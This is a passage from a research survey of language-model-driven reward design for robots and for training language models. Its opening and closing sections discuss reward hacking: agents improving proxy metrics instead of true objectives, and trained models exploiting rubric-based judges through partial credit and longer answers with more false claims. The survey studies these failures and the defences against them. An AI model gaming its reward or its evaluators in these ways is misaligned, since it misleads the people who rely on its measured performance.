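- **Shared history.** The gap was clear when author and judge saw the same number of earlier rounds. When one saw three rounds and the other saw one, it was no longer statistically significant.
- **Length of that history.** The gap was larger when both saw three earlier rounds than when both saw one.
- **The model.** GPT-4 also gave inflated scores, but the gap was smaller and the human scores rose in the later rounds.

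Pan and colleagues suggest that author and judge exploit the same misreadings of the criteria because they are the same model. Sharing a model cannot be the whole explanation, because a separate copy of GPT-3.5 scored each essay without seeing the conversation, and its scores stayed close to the human ones. Hiding the conversation from the judge therefore seems sensible. But the author never received the separate copy's scores as guidance, so the experiment does not show that such a judge would remain reliable if its scores were used that way.

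A loop can also improve the outcome it measures while making an unmeasured one worse. *LCO* (2026), which proposes a safeguard for such loops, had models repeatedly rewrite tweets to attract more engagement. Without the safeguard, toxicity increased in 50% to 80% of runs, depending on the model. Random changes would also increase toxicity about half the time, so the 50% figure is weak evidence that the loop makes tweets more toxic, but the 80% figure is stronger evidence.

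Running code does not remove the problem if the test only approximates the true objective. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* examines thousands of runs in which agents built on three frontier models repeatedly optimise code, and describes how an agent can improve an easy-to-compute measure without improving the true objective, or while making it worse. RLEF guards against one version of this by hiding its private tests from the model, which therefore cannot earn the reward by copying expected outputs from the error messages into its program.

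## Cheaper searches and trials on real robots (2024–2026)

A single run of Eureka trains up to 80 policies. Some of its successors search for better rewards with the same number of training runs, and others try to use far fewer. Most of this work was done only in simulation, and a reward that works well there can still be useless on a real robot.

### Keeping weaker rewards alive

In *REvolve*, Hazra, Sygkounas and colleagues (2024) argue that Eureka loses useful parts of weaker programs because it revises only the best one of each round, and that this can leave the search stuck on a program that did well early. REvolve instead keeps 13 small populations of reward programs. In each generation, GPT-4 writes 16 new programs, either by changing one component of an existing program (*mutation*) or by combining the best components of two (*crossover*). Programs with higher fitness are more likely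 to become parents. A new program joins a population only if it scores at least that population's average.

People supply the fitness scores. In each generation, ten people each watch 20 pairs of videos and pick the better behaviour in each pair, and the Elo chess rating system converts their choices into scores. The viewers also tick boxes for what they liked and what needs work, and GPT-4 receives this feedback when it revises a program.

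The tests covered simulated driving, a running humanoid and a robot hand opening a door, with seven generations of 16 training runs each. Eureka got the same human feedback and amount of training. New viewers then rated the best policies. REvolve scored 1575 against Eureka's 1499 in driving (a human driver scored 1586), 1586 against 1557 in running, and 1594 against 1522 with the door. On the usual Elo scale, the 76-point lead in driving means that viewers prefer REvolve's policy about 61% of the time. When both methods used automatic feedback and a hand-written fitness function, REvolve led by 80 to 118 points, so its advantage does not depend on human comments. However, each search used only two random seeds.

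REvolve uses as much compute as Eureka. One generation of driving policies took about 50 hours on 16 A100 processors, so seven generations take about two weeks.

The researchers also trained new policies on the winning driving reward in heavier traffic. The hand-written fitness function gave the resulting car 0.68, close to the human driver's 0.75. But the car lasted only 135 of the 1,000 steps on average, while the human driver completed them all. A search that relied on this fitness function could therefore select a car that soon crashes.

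### Design as a tree search

Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RF-Agent*, object that Eureka and REvolve make too little use of earlier attempts. RF-Agent stores every reward in a tree, where the children of a reward are its revisions. To decide what to revise next, it starts at the root and repeatedly moves to the child with the highest value of

U = q + λ(√(2 ln(N + 1) / n) + v)

Here q is the child's value, scaled from 0 to 1, and N and n are the numbers of visits to the parent and the child. The term v comes from the language model's estimate of how likely the reward is to produce an expert policy. The weight λ shrinks as the search goes on.

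Suppose one reward has q = 1 after ten visits and its sibling has q = 0.6 after two, with equal v. The square roots are 0.72 and 1.60. If λ is 0.5, the totals without v are 1.36 and 1.40, so the search tries the less explored reward. If λ has fallen to 0.1, the totals are 1.07 and 0.76, so the search returns to the reward with the higher q. After each training run, a reward's value moves towards that of its best child, so a poor reward's value can rise if one of its revisions succeeds.

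At the chosen reward, the model makes five kinds of edit:

- add, remove or restructure a component;
- change the weights;
- borrow components from high-scoring rewards elsewhere in the tree;
- reread the chain of revisions that led to this reward and build on what helped;
- write something unlike the other rewards in the tree.

An unreliable self-assessment does limited harm because v only affects the order of the search, and RF-Agent still trains a policy on each new reward and scores it with the fitness function.

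On seven Isaac Gym tasks, with 80 rewards per method and the small model GPT-4o-mini, RF-Agent averaged a human-normalised score of 1.70, compared with 0.63 for Eureka and 0.67 for the automatic version of REvolve. With the larger GPT-4o, RF-Agent scored 2.68, Eureka 2.00 and REvolve 2.03. On ten harder tasks with two robot hands, each method could try 512 rewards using GPT-4o-mini. On three of these tasks, including block stacking, Eureka and REvolve reached less than half the success rate of the human-written reward, while RF-Agent matched or slightly beat it. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that RF-Agent does not reduce the number of policies to train.

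### Rejecting a reward before training on it

CARD, which Sun, Liu and colleagues (2024) describe in *A Large Language Model-Driven Reward Design Framework via Dynamic Feedback*, tries to reduce the number of training runs. It trains a policy on GPT-4's first reward and stores some of the policy's successful and failed attempts. When GPT-4 revises the reward, CARD recalculates what the stored attempts would have earned. If the failed attempts would have earned more than the successful ones, CARD skips training on the revised reward and reports the problem to GPT-4.

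Suppose a robot arm has to unlock a door and earns 1 point for each step its gripper is near the lock. One stored attempt succeeded in 20 steps, 10 of them near the lock. Another failed after 100 steps, 90 of them near the lock. A revised reward adds 20 points for unlocking the door.

| Reward | Success: total | Success: per step | Failure: total | Failure: per step | CARD's decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
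| Near the lock | 10 | 0.5 | 90 | 0.9 | Reject |
| Near the lock, plus 20 for unlocking | 30 | 1.5 | 90 | 0.9 | Train |

CARD compares averages per step because a successful attempt usually ends early and has less time to collect rewards. But reinforcement learning maximises the total, and under the revised reward, hovering still earns 90 points while unlocking the door earns 30. CARD's test can therefore approve a reward with the same fault as the corridor robot's, and only the training run would reveal it. The test also needs at least one stored success, and training with a poor first reward may not produce one. CARD accepts a reward that gets at least 80% of the comparisons right.

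The researchers tested CARD on 12 simulated tasks with robot arms, using one initial program and two revisions per task. It matched or beat Eureka on all 12 and roughly matched or beat expert-written rewards on ten. It used about 14,000 tokens per task, compared with 663,000 for Eureka. Most of the saving comes from writing three programs instead of 96, since the screening test could skip at most two trainings. The experiment therefore gives stronger evidence that Eureka generates more programs than these tasks need, and weaker evidence that the screening works. In a separate test on three tasks, however, removing the feedback from the screening lowered performance.

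The computation each training run requires is a separate problem. In *Efficient Language-instructed Skill Acquisition via Reward-Policy Co-Evolution*, Huang, Chang and colleagues (2024) object to training a new policy from scratch for every reward and propose developing the reward and the policy together.

### Fitting the constants separately

A reward function can contain the right terms and still fail because its constants are wrong. *R\** (Li, Hao and colleagues, 2025) therefore handles structure and constants separately. It keeps a population of reward functions and recombines their components to find a good structure, then adjusts the constants so that the reward agrees with preferences between trajectories.

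The second step can use the Bradley–Terry formula. For example, the reward for lifting a cube might be −d + wh, where d is the distance from hand to cube, h is the cube's height and w is a weight. In one trajectory, the hand lifts the cube, and d adds up to 6 and h to 2. In another, the hand only hovers nearby, and the totals are 4 and 0. With w = 0.5, the returns are −5 and −4, and the formula gives the lift only a 27% chance of being preferred. With w = 2, the returns are −2 and −4, and the chance rises to 88%. A program can adjust w this way using recorded trajectories, without training a policy.

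*Learning Reward for Robot Skills Using Large Language Models via Self-Alignment* (2024) had already used disagreements over rankings to correct a reward's constants, and reports that this consistently improved the final policy. *Uncertainty-aware Reward Design Process* also chooses a reward's components separately from their strengths, because language models are poor at numerical optimisation, and it skips candidates that look redundant. R\* outperformed strong baselines and human-designed rewards on a range of robot tasks. But preferences can only set the constants of terms already in the reward, and those terms are still useful only if a policy can learn the task from them.

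### Reusing parts of earlier rewards

GPT-4 can also lose a good component when it rewrites a whole program, as it did when it dropped the running humanoid's low-torso penalty. In *Boosting Universal LLM Reward Design through Heuristic Reward Observation Space Evolution*, Heng, Zhao and colleagues (2025) keep a table of how often each state variable has appeared in a reward and how much success has been credited to it. They divide a reward's success equally among its variables. If a reward with four variables has a success rate of 80%, each variable gets 0.2, even one that contributed nothing. The method uses the same training budget as Eureka.

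*MLREF* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) stores the reward components themselves in a pool of modules. Each module has a name, a description and its own code, and a reward is a weighted sum of selected modules. The language model can add, delete, modify or rewrite modules. After training, MLREF merges the modules of the successful variants into the pool. If every variant falls too far below the best earlier result, MLREF restores the previous pool.

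A module's weight depends partly on the language model's judgement and partly on how closely the module's reward followed the policy's performance during training. This correlation can be misleading because a bonus for finishing the task will rise whenever the policy improves, even if another module caused the improvement.

The researchers compared MLREF with Eureka and RF-Agent on 17 tasks, using DeepSeek-V4-Flash for all three. MLREF trained 81 policies per task during its search, and the others trained 80. Its average was 25.2% higher than the best baseline's on the seven Isaac Gym tasks and 6.6% higher on the ten two-handed tasks. However, MLREF had the best score on only two of the two-handed tasks, while Eureka had the best on five.

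MLREF also tested removing one mechanism at a time on three tasks. Without the pool, the average fell to 73% of the full method's result, but almost all of the loss came from block stacking, where results varied widely. Replacing DeepSeek-V4-Flash with the older GPT-4o lowered the average to 41%, a larger drop than removing any single mechanism caused.

*R²E* (2026) gives the language model separate roles for exploring new rewards and refining stable ones, and keeps the best rewards from the whole search as references. It does not resolve how to learn from failed rewards or when to stop revising. Stopping at the right time matters because in CARD's tests, a third revision helped on two difficult tasks but made performance considerably worse on two others.

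### How much one cabinet matters

The Isaac Gym averages for RF-Agent and MLREF depend heavily on one task, in which a robot arm opens a cabinet. The human reward scored 0.11 on this task and the sparse reward 0.04, so the normalised score divides any improvement over the sparse reward by 0.07. MLREF's 0.997 becomes a normalised score of almost 14, while most of the others are between 0 and 2. Eureka capped each task's normalised score at 3 to limit this effect. The table gives the published averages and the averages for the other six tasks, calculated from the published scores.

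| Model and tasks | Eureka | REvolve, automatic | RF-Agent | MLREF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, all seven | 0.63 | 0.67 | 1.70 | – |
| GPT-4o-mini, without the cabinet | 0.83 | 0.88 | 1.25 | – |
| GPT-4o, all seven | 2.00 | 2.03 | 2.68 | – |
| GPT-4o, without the cabinet | 1.19 | 1.11 | 1.34 | – |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, all seven | 2.14 | – | 2.63 | 3.29 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, without the cabinet | 1.64 | – | 1.49 | 1.56 |

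(REvolve's published 0.67 does not match its individual scores, which average about 1.06.)

RF-Agent's advantage with the small model still holds under this check, and on these six tasks it did about as well with GPT-4o-mini as Eureka did with GPT-4o. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Eureka did slightly better than both newer methods. The improvement on the cabinet-opening task is real, but one task is weak support for a general claim about search methods. The results also suggest that a better search helps most when the model writing the rewards is weak.

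### Why a winning reward can fail on a robot

These searches choose rewards by how well policies do in a simulator, so they can favour behaviour that exploits the simulator's errors or demands too much of the motors. *DrEureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2024) tested this by running Eureka's search with and without safety instructions in the task description. The task was to make the Unitree Go1, a small four-legged robot, run at 2 metres per second.

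| Instructions to GPT-4 | Speed in simulation (m/s) | Speed on the robot (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Task only | 1.83 | 0 |
| Task and safety | 1.70 | 1.21 |

The policy that was faster in simulation made the robot drag three feet and a hip along the ground. Under this policy, the real robot fell face-first at the starting line. The reward function encouraged forward speed and penalised abrupt actions and rotation, but had no term for body height.

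The safety instructions specified a level torso 0.34 metres above the ground, smooth movements and joints within their limits. GPT-4 wrote a reward that multiplies five terms, for speed, height, orientation, joint limits and smoothness. If the other terms are perfect, a robot running at the target speed with its torso 0.2 metres too low receives a reward of e^(−1) = 0.37, while one running at 1.5 metres per second at the right height receives e^(−0.5) = 0.61. Exceeding a joint limit makes the whole reward zero.

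### Choosing the simulated physics

Even when the reward is safe, the simulator still differs from the real world. Engineers often use *domain randomization*, which varies properties such as friction and mass during training so that the policy learns to cope with the variation. If the ranges are too narrow, the policy may fail on an unfamiliar surface. If they are too wide, it may learn to use excessive force or not learn the task at all.

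DrEureka chooses the ranges in three steps:

1. It takes the policy trained with the safe reward and changes one physical property at a time, recording the values at which the policy still succeeds.
2. GPT-4 reads these limits and chooses which properties to vary and by how much. It does this 16 times, independently.
3. DrEureka trains policies with each of the 16 configurations, using the same reward.

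The running policy worked at every friction value from 0 to 10, for example, and GPT-4 chose 0.5 to 5 in one configuration. The policy also worked when gravity changed by up to 1 metre per second squared in either direction. GPT-4 chose 0.2, explaining that this could represent slight slopes. Since the test changes one property at a time, it can miss combinations that make the policy fail, such as a heavy load on a slippery floor.

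### Results on hardware

The group ran the policies on a real 5-metre track.

| Reward | Physics during training | Speed (m/s) | Distance (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | Human-chosen ranges | 1.32 | 4.17 |
| DrEureka | No variation | 1.21 | 4.17 |
| DrEureka | Human-chosen ranges | 1.35 | 4.83 |
| DrEureka | Full ranges the policy survived | 1.43 | 4.33 |
| DrEureka | Random choices within those ranges | 0.98 | 2.81 |
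| DrEureka | GPT-4's choices without the survival test | 0.09 | 0.31 |
| DrEureka | GPT-4's choices, average of 16 | 1.66 | 4.64 |
| DrEureka | GPT-4's choices, best of 16 | 1.83 | 5.00 |

With the same human-chosen ranges for the simulated physics, policies trained on DrEureka's reward were barely faster than those trained on the human one (1.35 m/s against 1.32 m/s). Most of the improvement came from GPT-4's choice of physics ranges, and GPT-4 chose well only when it was told which physics values the policy could still work under. Without that information, 15 of the 16 policies moved jerkily and dangerously, often triggering the motors' safety cut-off.

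The average of the 16 policies is a fairer comparison with the human design than the best one, because DrEureka cannot predict which will work and the researchers had to try them all on the robot to find the best. The human-designed policy had also learned to run at a range of speeds, not just the one tested.

In a second experiment, a robot hand had 20 seconds to rotate a cube, sensing only the angles of its own joints. The human-designed policy turned the cube 3.24 radians, about half a turn. DrEureka's policies averaged 4.67 radians, and the best reached 9.39. But DrEureka's policies held the cube for an average of only 16.3 seconds, while its best policy and the human-designed one held it for the full 20.

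The group then trained the four-legged robot to balance on a yoga ball, a task with no existing reward or physics settings. The simulator could not model a soft ball, so the group warned GPT-4 about the difference in the prompt. The robot stayed on the real ball for an average of 15.4 seconds in the laboratory, where a person held the robot on a horizontal leash, and for more than four minutes in outdoor runs.

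Ma and colleagues describe the process as free of human supervision, but this is true only of the search. People wrote the safety instructions beforehand, which included details such as the height of the torso and, for the yoga ball, a suitable scale for the penalty on motor force. An engineer with a new robot would have to supply similar knowledge.

### Revising the movement as well as the reward

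A more recent system, RoboForge, also gives the policy a movement to imitate. In *Agentic Robot Creation Through Generation, Verification, and Revision* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026), an agent built on GPT-6 Astra writes a reference motion and a reward, trains a policy and examines the result. It then decides whether to revise the motion, the reward or both, training at most three times per task. When a gorilla-shaped robot had to do a handstand, a Eureka-style method that revised only the reward failed after first lifting the rear legs. RoboForge had the robot fold its legs inward before tipping over, and the robot completed the handstand.

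In a study of 19 tasks on four robots, 57 people rated the results. RoboForge's average rating was 3.97, compared with 2.10 for the Eureka-style method and 3.60 for a version that never revised its reference motion. Most of the improvement therefore came from having a motion to imitate, with a smaller gain from revising it.

The researchers corrected the remaining faults in the agent's gorilla design, built it with 3D-printed parts and ran the learned behaviours on the robot without further training. The ratings are weaker evidence about hardware, since they include robots, such as an ostrich, that the group did not build.

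## Tasks with no ready-made measure of success (2024–2026)

Most of the searches described so far rely on a fitness function that someone has already written. Nobody has one for driving with good sportsmanship or giving sound medical advice, and defining success may take most of the effort in these tasks. Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, object that a fitness function can be as hard to design as the reward itself. Cardenoso and Caarls (2025), in *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks*, add that Eureka can refine a reward but cannot define good performance.

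REvolve filled the gap with human judges. *Language-Model-Assisted Bi-Level Programming for Reward Learning from Internet Videos* (Mahesheka, Xie and colleagues, 2024) was an early attempt to do without them during the search, replacing the fitness function with a short YouTube clip of a person or an animal. Gemini 1.5 Pro compares the clip with a video of the robot and suggests how to make the robot's movement more like the clip, and GPT-4o edits the reward code to match. The simulated robots learned movements such as a spider's jump and a dog's hop, and did better than robots trained with Eureka, whose simple fitness functions the group considers easy to exploit. But to measure this, the researchers needed an expert to tune a separate scoring function for each movement by trial and error, and they also asked ten people to rate the videos.

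### Racing without a fitness function

Sony AI's GT Sophy is an agent that has beaten top human players at the racing game Gran Turismo. Reinforcement learning experts and game designers refined its reward function over time. Ma, Subramanian and colleagues tried to match it from a one-sentence goal: "win races while obeying standard motorsport racing rules and maintaining good sportsmanship". Each search has four rounds, and each round goes as follows:

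1. GPT-4o reads the goal and a list of the game's variables. It describes the reward components in words, then writes code and a weight for each. It does this ten times independently, and fixes any program that crashes.
2. A filter compares the ten rewards with preferences collected in earlier rounds and keeps five.
3. The system trains a policy on each of the five.
4. A vision-language model, GPT-4.1, receives a 15-second clip from each of two policies, along with the game's data on the cars, and describes how they differ. It repeats this for up to three minutes of driving. A language model then reads all the descriptions and picks the better driver.
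5. After judging all ten pairs this way, the system ranks the policies with the Bradley–Terry formula. A person watches the winner and writes a comment, which GPT-4o receives in the next round together with the winning reward and its training statistics.

Like CARD's screening test, the filter applies each new reward to recorded attempts. A reward that matches P of the n stored preferences between drives scores (2P − n)/n. Matching eight out of ten gives 0.6, and a reward that ranks drives at random averages 0. The researchers later found that this score predicted the better policy reliably only with about 100 stored preferences. A whole search collected 40, so the filter was probably little better than choosing five rewards at random.

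The group ran ten searches with the full system and ten with each of two simpler versions. An agent counted as clean if it spent no more time in collisions or off the course than the worst of five GT Sophy agents.

| | Full system | One reward per round, no visual judge | Full system, comments from a model | GT Sophy | Human expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Searches that produced a clean agent | 10 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 3 of 10 | – | – |
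| Searches that beat GT Sophy | 3 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 1 of 10 | – | – |
| Average distance to the leading car, best agent | 243 m | 269 m | 320 m | 318 m | 549 m |

The human comments mattered more than the search. Eight of the ten agents were still clean without the search and the visual judge, but only three were when a model wrote the comments instead of people. The last row makes the search look better than it is by using the best agent from ten attempts, although the definition of a clean agent favours GT Sophy.

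One of the researchers wrote all the comments. The group had also tidied the names and descriptions of the game's variables and reused GT Sophy's training settings. The search also requires a lot of computation. Training GT Sophy takes about ten days on one A100 processor and a dozen PlayStation 4 consoles. The search needs 20 runs, each a fifth as long, which would take about 40 days on the same equipment.

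Most of GPT-4o's rewards used similar components. By adjusting the components' weights, the researchers could make nearly all the rewards agree closely with the best one, so better weights might make the searches more consistent. When they adjusted the weights of two poor rewards, both led to better finishing positions, but in one case the agent also collided more.

The visual judge agreed with people 74% of the time, while people agreed with each other 79% of the time. But racing does have measures of success, such as finishing position, collisions and time off the course. The researchers could use these to evaluate the agents, but withheld them from the search. They also tried two goals that are harder to measure, racing in reverse and drifting as much as possible. People who watched the results judged that one search was enough for each goal, but there was no other method to compare the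 results with.

### Scoring each part of a task from video

A single judgment of a whole drive reveals little about which part of the reward to change. Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*, therefore use GPT-5 to split an instruction into subtasks and write rewards with a component for each one. After training, GPT-5 uses videos of each policy to score every subtask from 0 to 1 and explain the score. Their system, RDA, selects the reward with the highest average score in each round. GPT-5 then revises both the wording of the subtasks and the reward code.

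In one example, a humanoid had to walk to a package, stand behind it, maintain contact and push it to a target. The first policies got the package there by leaning on it. GPT-5 scored the subtask of placing both hands on the package at 0.5 and noted that the hands had only weak contact. It then multiplied the reward for moving the package by a new term, the smaller of the two hands' contact values. If one hand's value is 0.8 and the other's is 0, the new term is 0 (their average would be 0.4), so the robot earns nothing for moving the package until it uses both hands.

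The policy was completing the task early in the search, but its *alignment*, a rating of how well it followed the instruction, rose from 0.30 to 0.68 over the later rounds. Eureka's policy, which threw the package, scored 0.28.

Throwing the package clearly breaks the instruction to maintain contact. Leaning on it is less clearly wrong, because the instruction printed with this example does not mention hands. GPT-5 added the requirement about hands when it wrote the subtasks. The user may well have wanted it, but a user who disagreed would have to notice it in the list of subtasks.

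The group compared RDA with Eureka using the same model, instructions and computing budget. On 12 tabletop tasks for robot arms, the two were close. RDA had a success rate of 0.90 and alignment of 0.95, and Eureka scored 0.87 on both. On four humanoid tasks, RDA had higher alignment (0.70 to Eureka's 0.47), but its success rate of 0.42 was slightly lower than Eureka's. In a separate test on two tasks, adding the video analysis to a version of Eureka raised alignment from 0.35 to 0.82. Adding subtasks hardly changed alignment but raised the success rate from 0.83 to 1.

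The alignment ratings came from GPT-4.1, which rated five videos of each policy four times each. RDA had also chosen its rewards using a vision-language model's assessments, whereas Eureka had not, so any preference shared by GPT-5 and GPT-4.1 would favour RDA. Ratings from people would have been better evidence. Visual judges can also make learning worse, as an untuned one could on harder tasks in the system that *Self-Improving Embodied Agents* (2026) describes.

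### Letting the model write the metrics

Cardenoso and Caarls had language models write the fitness function itself. Their system, LEARN-Opt, starts from a written description of the robot and the goal, without the simulator's source code. One model reasons about what good behaviour would look like and proposes a metric, such as average forward speed. Another writes one program that scores recorded attempts by that metric and a second that ranks the results. LEARN-Opt does this three times to produce three "analysers", which vote on the best reward in each of five rounds.

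The researchers ran ten searches per task with LEARN-Opt and ten with Eureka, using the small model GPT-4.1 nano for LEARN-Opt. They then trained new policies on each final reward with four new random seeds and evaluated the policies with their own human-written metrics. The last column comes from a version of LEARN-Opt that also used those metrics during the search.

| Task and measure | Original reward | Eureka, best / average | LEARN-Opt, best / average | With human metrics, average |
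|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, speed | 7.04 | 7.82 / 5.55 | 8.07 / 5.30 | 7.01 |
| Humanoid, speed | 5.79 | 5.90 / 3.99 | 5.42 / 4.46 | 4.53 |
| Cabinet, share of time open | 0.36 | 0.26 / 0.07 | 0.52 / 0.15 | 0.16 |
| Quadcopter, distance from target (lower is better) | 0.42 | 0.34 / 0.54 | 0.39 / 0.75 | 0.46 |
| Pole balancing, error × 1,000 (lower is better) | 4.80 | 4.52 / 5.02 | 3.40 / 5.59 | 6.88 |

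LEARN-Opt's best reward beat the original on four of the five tasks, but its average reward was worse than the original on all five, and so was Eureka's. Cardenoso and Caarls conclude that users should run several searches and keep the best result. But they picked the best of the ten rewards with their own metrics, which LEARN-Opt is supposed to make unnecessary. A user without such a metric would have ten rewards, most of them poor, and no tested way to choose among them.

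Using human-written metrics during the search also improved the average result on every task except pole balancing, and for the ant it reduced the standard deviation between searches from 2.50 to 0.41. The voting system therefore worked, but less consistently than a simple measure written by a person. Larger models may write better metrics, although the average result stayed below the original reward for almost every model the researchers tried.

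### Rubrics for open-ended answers

Training language models raises the same problem. A program can check the answer to a sum, but not whether medical advice is sound. Asking another model for a score out of ten is possible, but it leaves the judge to decide what matters. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, instead give the judge a *rubric*, a list of criteria written for that particular question. If cⱼ is 1 when an answer meets criterion j and 0 when it does not, and wⱼ is the criterion's weight, the reward is

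r = Σ wⱼcⱼ / Σ wⱼ

A language model writes the rubric, usually from a reference answer. It labels each criterion as essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid, and the researchers give these labels weights of 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9, respectively. GPT-4o-mini then judges the answers of the model being trained, and GRPO uses the resulting scores as rewards.

One question in their medical dataset asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give a 65-kilogram patient, whose blood is dangerously acidic, in the first four hours. The reference answer calculates a full dose of 780 milliequivalents (mEq), but recommends starting with about 150. Suppose a model calculates correctly and recommends the right dose, but explains very little:

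| Criterion, shortened | Weight | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Uses the right formula for the full dose | 1.0 | Yes |
| Recommends about 150 mEq over four hours | 1.0 | Yes |
| Explains why the first dose is only partial | 0.7 | No |
| Shows the steps of the calculation | 0.7 | Yes |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood values | 0.7 | Yes |
| Interprets the patient's base deficit | 0.3 | No |
| Mentions the risk of correcting too fast | 0.9 | No |

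The criteria it meets have a total weight of 3.4 out of 5.3, so its reward is 0.64. An answer that met all seven criteria but also said the patient needs no further blood tests would get a perfect score of 1, because no criterion covers that dangerous advice. An answer that included ten pages of irrelevant text around the dose could also score 1. If the reference answer gave the wrong dose, the rubric would reward answers that repeated it.

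In another version, called *implicit*, the judge received the whole rubric and gave a single score from 1 to 10. This version did best overall, although its scores are harder to explain. Compared with training on a judge's score without a rubric, it produced relative improvements of up to 31% on HealthBench, which contains medical conversations with criteria written by physicians, and of 7% on GPQA-Diamond, which contains difficult multiple-choice science questions.

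In a smaller experiment, rubrics and reference answers contributed about equally to the gain, and worked better together. Models trained on a plain score reached 23.9% on HealthBench. Giving the judge a reference answer raised this to 31.7%, and giving it a rubric written without one raised it to 32.0%. A rubric based on the reference answer reached 35.9%, about as good as one written by physicians (34.8%). *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) also cites work in which combining rubric rewards with rewards for answers that a program can check did better than using either alone.

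### Who checks the replacement

Each of these methods replaces the fitness function, but the researchers still needed another measure to find out whether the replacement worked.

| Method | What replaces the fitness function | What the researchers used to check the results |
|---|---|---|
| Mahesheka and colleagues | A model's comparison with an expert video | An expert-tuned score and ten human raters |
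| Gran Turismo system | A model's choice between drives, and a person's comments | Finishing position, collisions and time off the course |
| RDA | GPT-5's scores for subtasks | GPT-4.1's ratings and the benchmark's own test of success |
| LEARN-Opt | Votes by three model-written programs | Human-written metrics |
| Rubrics as Rewards | Model-written criteria, judged by GPT-4o-mini | Physicians' criteria, also judged by GPT-4o-mini, and multiple-choice questions |

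In the last row, the same model judged the answers during training and on HealthBench, so a policy that had learned to exploit the judge's mistakes could score well on both. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, including Gunjal, tested for this in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026). They trained models on medical and scientific questions with either GPT-4o-mini or the stronger GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. Three models more capable than either judge then checked the answers against the same criteria.

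With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the training reward kept rising while the panel's scores levelled off. At regular intervals, the researchers checked the criteria that the judge had newly marked as met. The share of these that all three panel members rejected rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the stronger judge, the share stayed between 15% and 28% and did not rise. Both judges made the same kinds of mistakes. They accepted answers that met only part of a criterion, gave credit for things that were not in the answer, or accepted statements that were on the right topic but made a different claim.

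The rubrics were also incomplete, so a stronger judge did not solve the problem. When the panel compared medical answers using the rubric, it preferred the model trained with the stronger judge on 85.8% of questions, but without the rubric it preferred the model from before training on 78.4%. On a scale of 1 to 7, training raised completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91. About 90% of the rubrics' weight was on things an answer should contain, so the model learned to write longer answers with more claims, including more false ones.

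Listing what a good answer should include is much easier than listing every way it could go wrong. When Gunjal and colleagues removed the pitfall criteria in an experiment, the result did not change, which suggests that the model-written pitfalls caught few mistakes. Mahmoud's group had checked the panel against human experts on individual criteria, but not on which answer is better overall, so the 78.4% depends on the judgments of three language models.

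### Making rubrics harder to exploit

*A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) describes rubric exploitation as overfitting to a fixed set of criteria. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) applies a standard remedy for overfitting by randomly leaving out some of the criteria at each training step. It uses the same selection for every answer to a question so that GRPO can still compare them. This prevents the model from relying on a single easy criterion at every step.

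They also used GPT-4o-mini as the judge for training and a stronger judge for checking. On science questions, the stronger judge's score for an 8-billion-parameter model peaked at 67.5% and then fell by 21.5 points. With about half the criteria left out (dropout), the score peaked at 69.8% and fell by 16.4 points, so dropout slows the decline but doesn't prevent it. Stopping the ordinary training at its peak would have produced a better model than training to the end with dropout, but finding the peak requires the stronger judge, which costs about 20 times as much per token.

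Mahmoud and colleagues propose a signal for when to stop training that needs no outside judge. The model answers questions with the rubric in its prompt, and the researchers calculate the probability it assigns to the same answers without the rubric. As the model learns the rubric's criteria, the difference between the probabilities with and without the rubric shrinks. In all four of their main runs, this difference was smallest within 100 training steps of the panel's highest score. The signal cannot reveal criteria that are missing from the rubric.

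*RubricArmor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) looks for criteria missing from a rubric before training starts. One model tries to write a bad answer that meets every criterion. For example, if a rubric for a question about France checks only that the answer names Paris as the capital, the model can name Paris but place it in Asia. If a second model confirms that the fault is serious, a third revises the rubric to catch it. This repeats for up to seven rounds. *MetaRubric* (2026) instead revises the criteria during training, using mistakes the policy actually makes.

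On nine sets of answer pairs, RubricArmor's rubrics scored the better answer higher 77.1% of the time, compared with 70.1% for rubrics that a model wrote in one attempt. Training with them also produced the best model in 13 of 15 comparisons. But the same model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, wrote the bad answers, confirmed their faults and repaired the rubrics. If it cannot detect that a medical claim is false, none of these steps will add a criterion against that claim.

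## Learning stored in prompts and memory (2023–2026)

Some methods store feedback as text in a prompt or memory, rather than combining several judgements into one score as a rubric does, and leave the agent's weights fixed. Reflexion did this for one task at a time. Its successors try to collect lessons that also help with new tasks.

### Why words can teach faster than scores

A three-digit lock has 1,000 combinations. If the only feedback is whether the lock opened, someone who tries them in turn needs about 500 attempts on average. If a helper also says after each attempt which digits are wrong, the person can keep the right digits and change all the wrong ones at once. This takes about eight attempts on average and never more than ten.

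This speed depends on the helper being right. If the middle digit is 7 and the helper once says that 7 is wrong, someone who crosses it off will never open the lock. If such mistakes are random and affect one report in ten, the person can enter each combination three times and go with the majority, which is wrong only 2.8% of the time. But if the helper firmly believes that the middle digit isn't 7, asking again won't help. Trying all 1,000 combinations is slow but doesn't depend on the helper.

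Xu, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees*, turn this intuition into a theorem. An agent repeatedly chooses an action and receives feedback in words, while the reward stays hidden. A *hypothesis* is a description of the problem that determines both the rewards and the feedback. For the lock, each possible combination is a hypothesis. The theorem needs three assumptions:

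- The true hypothesis is among those the agent considers, and the agent can work out what reward any action would earn under each of them.
- The agent can check whether a piece of feedback fits a hypothesis. The check gives a penalty of 0 if they are consistent and up to 1 if they are not.
- The feedback is *unbiased*, meaning that for every action the true hypothesis has the lowest average penalty, or ties for it.

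The third assumption allows the helper to make random mistakes but rules out the fixed false belief. It would also rule out a model that criticises its own work and makes the same mistake every time.

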